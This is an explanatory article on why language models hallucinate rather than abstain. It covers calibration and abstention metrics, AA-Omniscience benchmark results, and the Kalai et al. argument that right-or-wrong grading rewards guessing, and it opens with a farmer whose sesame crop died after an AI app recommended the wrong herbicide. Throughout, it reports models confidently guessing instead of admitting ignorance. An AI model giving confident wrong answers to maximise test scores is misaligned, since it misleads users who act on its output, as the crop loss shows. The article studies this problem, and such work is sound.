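# Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know, and how to check their answers before acting

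## Confidence, calibration and abstention

Large language models, the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give a definite answer when they lack the knowledge for one. When that answer is wrong, it reads just like a correct one. Researchers call these plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations. Many do no harm because nobody acts on them.

A sesame farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, acted on one. In July 2026 the 67-year-old, whom the Chinese press calls only by his surname, Wu, asked an AI app how to rid his fields of weeds and insects. The app produced a complete plan for aerial spraying, with two herbicides and two insecticides. One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which local dealers sell for soybean fields and which kills sesame. The seedlings began to die the next day, and Wu lost 150 mu of them, about ten hectares. He had distrusted the app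 at first, according to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), but after more than a year of mostly sound answers he followed it completely. When he asked afterwards what had gone wrong, the app named fomesafen. So the relevant fact was within its reach, or at least it was once the question came with dead seedlings attached. Small print above the chat warned that AI output may be wrong and needs checking. Wu had never noticed it. (TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* covers the case in English.)

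### How a model comes to answer at all

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. This process can produce an answer even when the model lacks the relevant fact. The model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens likely enough at that point.

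Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in this collection is labelled true or false. Post-training then uses examples, human preferences and graded tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Many current systems also work as agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. An agent in Wu's place might have ordered the herbicide and booked the spraying itself.

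In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. A reader who saw all three answers could tell that at least two were wrong, but a reader who saw only one would have had no warning.

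Being right, knowing how likely one is to be right, and declining to answer when that likelihood is low are separate abilities, though discussions of such failures often conflate them. A strong quiz player, for example, may be poor at telling which of her own answers are doubtful. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

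### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues take the standard example, a weather forecaster, from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who required in 1982 that it rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A weaker test compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain, so a forecaster can pass it if overestimates on some days cancel out underestimates on others.

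Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states a confidence for each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |

The top row shows overconfidence, meaning confidence higher than the share of answers that are right. Someone who relies on the 90% figure would expect ten errors in those hundred answers, but there are forty.

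Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. Sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. Take the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For the table, ECE = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.165, where 0 is the best possible score.

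The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 at 50% confidence and gets 60 right, the ECE is 0.10 when each group has its own bin. If all 200 answers share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of models' confidence in African languages, uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, because bins of equal width give biased estimates when confidence values cluster or samples are small.

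### Telling good answers from bad

A low ECE is worth less than it sounds. Compare two imaginary models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right.

| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Model B | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Both models have an ECE of exactly zero. Model A always gives its average accuracy as its confidence, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. With Model B, the user can accept only the more confident half of the answers and get five errors instead of forty.

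Unlike Model A, Model B has discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B about 0.81.

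Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A model that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is far too confident in the wrong ones. Overconfidence is comparatively easy to correct, because with enough checked answers someone can measure how often the model is right when it reports 95% and replace that figure with the measured rate. Relabelling doesn't improve the ranking, because, as Grimbly notes, any correction that keeps confidence values in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

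Real systems can also have a low ECE but rank cases poorly. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, a 2026 paper on failures in open models, reports detectors for one rare kind of error with an ECE below 0.02. Their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so some ranked cases no better than chance. ECE can hide other differences too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three measures of a model's confidence and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to distinguish statistically. Yet a signal based on behavioral consensus had more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels, and a buyer who looked only at ECE would have missed this difference. The ECE comparison is rough because it pooled somewhat different questions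 for each signal.

### Coverage, and the price of silence

Even Model B answers every question. Calibration describes the confidence levels a model attaches to its answers, but whether to answer is a separate decision. A perfectly calibrated model can still give a guess with "30%" attached or, worse, give the guess without the number.

Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or information. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If Model B abstains on the half of the questions where it is less confident, coverage drops from 100% to 50% and selective risk from 40% to 10%, but it also loses 15 correct answers. A model that abstained on every question would make no errors but would be useless.

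Accuracy alone does not show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In figures that OpenAI published in 2025 for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong because it abstained on 52%.

How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to give up 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The published AUROC values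 they reviewed for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, because they come from a simulation and some of the published values are for models as old as GPT-4, but the finding that better discrimination preserves more correct answers seems solid.

Grimbly found a more severe case on multiple-choice questions, where seven open models had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages. The models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding their English error rate, and recalibration did not raise that share. Lower accuracy accounts for part of this, since the questions may be harder for a model in Hausa or Wolof than in English.

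### What does not count as abstention

A safety refusal can look like an abstention. But a model that declines to explain how to turn a pesticide into a weapon does so because someone could use the answer to cause harm, and it may have all the facts it needs to answer. Counting such refusals as abstentions overstates how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

Vague hedging keeps the answer and adds a general qualifier, such as "results may vary" or "consult a specialist". Wu's app was an extreme case, because its small print showed the same warning above every answer, good or bad. Yona and colleagues argue that uniform hedging doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, even when its strength matches the overall error rate. A doubt about one particular item ("this may not be safe on sesame") would have been much more useful to Wu. They propose such specific hedges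 as a third option beside answering and abstaining, and would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors made without one. Giving a less precise answer is different from hedging. For example, "sometime in autumn" is still an answer about Kalai's birthday, and a correct one.

Other questions are missing information that anyone would need to answer them. If Wu had asked for a dose without naming the crop, the sensible response would have been to ask which crop he meant. If he couldn't say, abstaining would again be an option.

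### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This beats zero when p + pL > L, that is, when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t, above which answering is better than abstaining. The table gives the average score for three penalties at three chances of being right.

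| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Score at p = 0.6 | Score at p = 0.8 | Score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, t is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Someone who wants answers only when confidence exceeds t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in test instructions. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which must be a slip, since their formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The average score is p − t, so the rule is still to answer only when p exceeds t.

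The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual modern statement, set out in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and a correct classification has a loss of 0. The system should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above.

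The value of L depends on the user's situation. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer loses about as much as a right one gains. For Wu, a right answer saved some weeding and a wrong one destroyed the crop, so L was probably well above 9, and an answer with a 90% chance of being right would still not have been worth acting on. Scoring abstention as zero is also a simplification, since weeds keep growing while a farmer waits. If abstaining carries a loss of s, the threshold falls to (L − s)/(1 + L).

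Discrimination now affects the score. At L = 3, Model B scores 45 − 15 = 30 points by answering only the half of the questions on which it is confident. Model A has the same knowledge and the same perfect calibration, but its best possible score is zero, which it gets by abstaining on every question.

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. Small errors often do no damage, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with t at 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Overconfidence does damage when it puts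 an answer above the threshold that belongs below it. In the first table, the model gave a hundred answers at 90% confidence. If L is 3, the threshold is 75%, so the model answers all hundred and, by its stated confidence, should score 90 − 30 = 60 points. But only sixty of the answers are right and forty are wrong, so it scores 60 − 120 = −60.

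## How often current models admit they do not know

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The questions are closed-book, so models must answer without search or documents.

### Questions and grading

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) generated the original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* with an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent took facts from authoritative academic and industry sources and turned each into a question with one short, exact answer. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The agent rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to Privy Council cases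 decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough. The error rates therefore apply to expert-level questions and are probably much higher than for the questions people usually ask a chatbot.

The benchmark's instructions tell the model to give only the answer, but to make it clear if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. So the benchmark measures how often models abstain when invited to. Few users add such a line to their questions, and models may well guess more without it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors, but these instructions don't, so the level of confidence needed to answer is left to each model.

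A second model grades each response. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the four grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Grade | Example response |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a reliable source |

Some of the grading rules are debatable. A model that gives a NumPy version as "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0" is marked "incorrect", although few people would call that a hallucination. Outright refusals and empty responses count as "not attempted", so a safety refusal gets the same grade as an admission of ignorance. A response that says the model doesn't know and then suggests two names, one of them right, also counts as "not attempted".

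Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for questions not attempted. The three published measures are then:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the original paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It sets the error penalty L at 1, so the confidence threshold is 50%. Jackson and colleagues call this penalty harsh and suggest a later version might halve it, but it would have been far too mild for Wu.

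Version 1.1 of the benchmark replaced the original in October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that models had mostly mastered and the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and fixed faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, instead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the original paper used. Most models score lower on version 1.1 even though the models themselves have not changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

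### The leaders in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It was run at its maximum effort setting, which lets it reason longest before it answers. The models with the lowest hallucination rates are Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both with 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%.

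Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. If it answered 79% of questions correctly and its net score (correct minus wrong) is 67, it answered about 12% wrong. The other 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Dividing the 12% it got wrong by the 21% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

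The 57% hallucination rate means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 57%. Of the 91 questions to which it gave a right or wrong answer, it got 12 wrong, or about 13%.

Carbon's accuracy was at most about 66%. With its hallucination rate of 4%, a higher accuracy would have given it one of the leaderboard's three highest net scores, and settings of Fable 5.2 hold all three. At most 4% of Carbon's responses were wrong, since that would be the share with no right answers, and the share falls as accuracy rises. Carbon therefore gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but it may also have given far fewer right ones.

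The next table scores Fable 5.2 against Carbon at three assumed levels of accuracy. All figures are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Carbon, if 60% accurate | 60 | 1.6 | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| Carbon, if 40% accurate | 40 | 2.4 | 38 | 33 | 18 |
| Carbon, if 20% accurate | 20 | 3.2 | 17 | 10 | −9 |

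When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Carbon, whatever Carbon's accuracy. At a penalty of 3, Carbon needs an accuracy of about 49% to match Fable 5.2. At a penalty of 9, it needs only about 5%, but a user would then do better to ask neither model. The table is based on the assumption that both models keep behaving as they did in the test. If a user told Fable 5.2 that errors were heavily penalized, it might abstain more and so score better at a penalty of 9.

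Accuracy matters most to someone who will check every answer or is collecting ideas. When people will act on answers without checking them, the share of all questions answered wrongly matters more, weighted by the harm an error would do. The hallucination rate is most useful to someone whose questions are likely to lie beyond what any model knows, such as the bylaws of a small town. It shouldn't be used alone, because a tiny model can get an excellent rate by abstaining on nearly everything, and the few answers it gives may still be bad.

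The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 answered one more question in every hundred correctly instead of abstaining. It would have 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 others, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% with no additional errors. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, so this improvement would lower the combined contribution of the two parts from 10.04 points to 10.00.

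### From November 2025 to September 2026

Version 1 covers the benchmark's first year. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. One model attempted 42% of the questions, and the others each attempted at least 65%.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterwards that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead with a net score of 13. It was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, previously the most accurate model, which puts its accuracy at about 53%. With a net score of 13, about 40% of its responses were therefore wrong. Gemini 3 Pro led because it answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 85% of the time (its hallucination rate) instead of declining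 to answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had raised the record score to 33, and that Claude Fable 5 then raised it to 40, mainly through higher accuracy. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

A one-point lead means little here, because Fable 5's own score rose three points between June and August, when Artificial Analysis listed it at 43. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found almost no variation in their scores. The set-up may have changed. The Fable scores also reflect more than one model, because Anthropic's service passes questions that its safety filters flag to another Claude model. In the June tests this happened in about 8% of tasks across the whole Intelligence Index,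 mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

The table compares some models from the start and end of the period, all tested on version 1. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Tested | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
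| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate in this group, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.1 had almost three times Haiku's hallucination rate, and about three quarters of its answers were right. Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers overall than Claude 4.1 Opus but was more likely to guess when it didn't know the right answer. Most of the year's gain for Anthropic's models came from knowing more, and they did not get better at admitting what they didn't know.

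Larger or more capable models aren't reliably better at admitting they don't know, either. Among open models, which anyone can download, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger and more capable models from the Kimi K2 family because its hallucination rate was 51%, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) counted among the lowest at the time. Rankings also changed with the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

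### Two releases in opposite directions

In early September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each brought out a new model, and on this benchmark the two changed in opposite ways.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 abstains less than Fable 5 did. Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic test it before release, found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Out of every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 672 right answers and 238 wrong ones, compared with 654 and 220 for Fable 5. Both counts rose by 18, so the net score, right answers minus wrong ones, did not change.

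Whether that is an improvement depends on the error penalty. At L = 1 the two changes cancel out exactly, so the net score is the same for both models. At any higher penalty, the newer model is the worse choice. At L = 3, for instance, it scores about −4.2 per 100 questions, compared with about −0.6 for the older model.

Claude Opus 5, an earlier and cheaper model, had already moved the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put its hallucination rate at 50% and attributed the rise to the model answering more often when unsure. The rate must have been higher at maximum effort, where an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 imply about 62%, so the 50% figure may come from a lower effort setting.

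By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra's other top settings had net scores of 43 and 44. If maximum effort scored about the same, its accuracy was about 62%, and wrong answers fell from roughly 39% of all questions with Sol to about 19% with Astra. The accuracy gain can explain only a few of those 20 points. Most of the rest presumably came from Astra abstaining where Sol would have guessed.

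Astra and Fable 5.1 reached nearly the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answered more often, giving about five more right answers and four or five more wrong ones per 100 questions. With three points deducted for each wrong answer (L = 3), Astra would score about +4 and Fable 5.1 about −4. Either model would suit a quiz team, but a pharmacist, whose wrong answer could harm someone, should prefer Astra or, better, look the answer up.

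### Other kinds of not knowing

AA-Omniscience covers one kind of ignorance, where an answer exists but the model hasn't learned it. Its makers deliberately removed most other kinds. For example, they deleted a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity at a price of 70 cents per pound, because they judged it too ambiguous to repair. People often ask such questions outside a benchmark, and a model could lead the ranking without ever asking a user for a missing detail.

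The questions also contain no false premises, such as a request for the date of a court ruling that never happened, because each must have exactly one correct answer. Each question is asked separately, so the test doesn't measure how a model behaves in a long conversation, where a user may press it for an answer after it has abstained, or it may build on its own earlier mistake.

Artificial Analysis also asks a model each question only once, so its results don't show whether the model would repeat its answer. Ten repeated runs by Jackson and colleagues show that the total score is stable, but individual answers can change between runs even when the total doesn't. If DeepSeek-V3 had been asked only once for Adam Kalai's birthday, any of the three dates it gave would have counted as one wrong answer, and the inconsistency would have been missed.

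All the questions in the original set are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Given Grimbly's results for African languages, a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model behaves in Hausa, or even in Chinese.

### When the model can search

Tests of memory still matter now that many people use models that can search the web, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that hasn't learned this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find useless pages.

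A model also has to detect when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems with search, because they would use search for the questions they can't answer. The rough calculation below shows how much this could matter. It assumes that a model searches only where it would otherwise have abstained or given a partial answer, and that searching produces the right answer 90% of the time. The results are per 100 questions and use the version 1 figures.

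| Model | Right from memory | Wrong from memory | Passed to search | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 75 |

Haiku would overtake GPT-5, which had more than twice as much knowledge, and would come within about three points of Fable 5.1. The 90% is an assumption that favors Haiku, since a model with little knowledge may also search badly. Still, searching could prevent errors that models make by guessing.

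Many real systems don't answer from memory alone. Some search for almost any factual question, so it hardly matters whether the model would have guessed. Their remaining errors come from poor pages or from good pages that the model misreads, and closed-book scores don't measure how common those errors are. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore scores answers from memory and answers found by search separately in its FACTS benchmarks. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on the memory questions and by 55% on the search questions, so progress on one only roughly predicts progress on the other.

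A user of such a system could treat Fable 5.2's 12% as a rough warning about answers the model gives without looking anything up, at least on hard questions. The figure is of little use for judging answers the model bases on a page it has opened. The user often can't tell from an answer's wording which kind it is.

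## Why training and testing encourage guessing

Some current models abstain on nearly everything they don't know, so ignorance alone can't explain why others guess. The best-known explanation is that pretraining produces plausible errors as a statistical by-product, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, sets out this argument. It is a revision of the 2025 preprint that describes DeepSeek-V3 guessing Kalai's birthday. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

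For a new example, they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The Production Guild of Great Britain uses the abbreviation, but none of the chatbots mentioned it, declined to answer, or asked where the user had seen the letters.

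### From writing text to judging it

A model can repeat the falsehoods in its training text. Kalai and colleagues wanted to show that a pretrained model will generate errors even if every statement in that text is true.

They do this by comparing writing with an easier task. Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then make up a deck of cards. Half the cards carry valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half carry errors picked at random. The task, called Is-It-Valid, is to sort the deck. Any pretrained model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise to reject it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any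 such model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

The terms are as follows.

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the deck that the rule sorts wrongly.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ is a mismatch between the model and its training text. Take every text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. These texts make up some share of the model's output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

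For errors that the rule wrongly accepts, the factor of 2 holds because each error appears in the deck with probability 1/(2|E|), but the rule accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The two subtracted terms come from the valid statements that the rule wrongly rejects. The model gives these statements too little probability, so it must give the missing probability to other texts. Some may go to texts above the threshold, which δ allows for. The rest is spread over texts below it, and at most |V| / |E| of that can be on valid texts.

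To illustrate the bound, suppose a model knows only that someone was born on one of 365 days and gives each day a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the rule rejects them all and δ is 0. The rule is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the examples, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73% to two decimal places.

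Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large because the texts above the threshold made up more of the model's output than of the training text, scaling their probabilities down would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made such a simple change. With δ small, a model can avoid errors only where it can tell valid statements from invalid ones.

### Facts that appear only once

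Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate. If one birthday statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday. New statements from the same kinds of source should resemble the removed one, so about 20% of them should concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

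A pretrained model imitates its training text, which gives a date for these people, so the model gives one too. Nothing it has read helps it choose the right day, so it will be wrong about them 364 times out of 365, and its error rate on all birthdays will be about 20%. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Because the missing birthdays played no part in training, they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training finished, and no algorithm can predict such a draw, however large the model.

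The exact result has a margin that summaries leave out. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, a hundred million examples guarantee an error rate of about 18%, and a million guarantee only about 8%. The lost points are a safety margin in the proof, and the true rate could well be 20% in both cases. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be much higher. A simple program that memorises every answer it has seen, and otherwise abstains as often as the training text does or picks at random, has an error rate barely above the singleton rate. They report that experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely bear out the relationship.

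The 20% applies when users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people will see a higher error rate. Adding statements such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" to the training text would only partly help, because a pretrained model learns how often people admit ignorance in writing but wouldn't necessarily admit it on the questions it can't answer.

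Every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is zero. The lower bound on errors is then also zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

Letter counting fails for another reason, since the word itself contains all the information needed. DEEPSEEK has one D, but when asked to count the Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went as high as 6 and 7. The model processes the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. This kind of reasoning can correct a counting error, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data.

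Kalai and colleagues attribute counting errors to a poor model, meaning one badly suited to a pattern that does exist. Their extreme example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicts each word from the two before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model must be wrong at least half the time.

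Invented references probably belong here too. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear on many pages and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, and it would mean the singleton rate doesn't account for some of the errors people complain about most.

### Errors that a model can avoid

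None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial counterexample, a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates ordinary text very poorly, and the bound is strong only for models that imitate text well.

A model can avoid errors on the birthday collection by abstaining. Suppose post-training teaches it to say "I don't know" whenever it has not seen the person's birthday. It then makes no errors, but it abstains in 20% of cases where the training text has a date. This raises δ to about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound, so the minimum error rate it guarantees falls to zero.

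Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, and they conclude that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. In the usual advice to make models better calibrated, the word has a different meaning, so their conclusion doesn't contradict it. Their δ compares how often a model writes certain text with how often such text occurs, whereas ordinary calibration compares stated confidence with results. The abstaining model has a large δ, but it can still be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A pretrained model can have a δ of zero without ever stating a confidence.

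### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, the errors that remain need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues look for one in how developers test models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Because errors carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and guessing never lowers the score. An answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, and at least one such answer must exist because there are finitely many candidates and one of them is correct. The proof also covers models with search, since a search that finds nothing leaves the model with the same choice between guessing and abstaining.

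How much a model gains by guessing depends on the question. Guessing should produce about three right answers on a thousand unknown birthdays, but at least 250 on a thousand multiple-choice questions with four options. The incentive to guess is therefore much stronger on multiple-choice tests than on questions whose answer is a name or a date, although the same argument applies to both.

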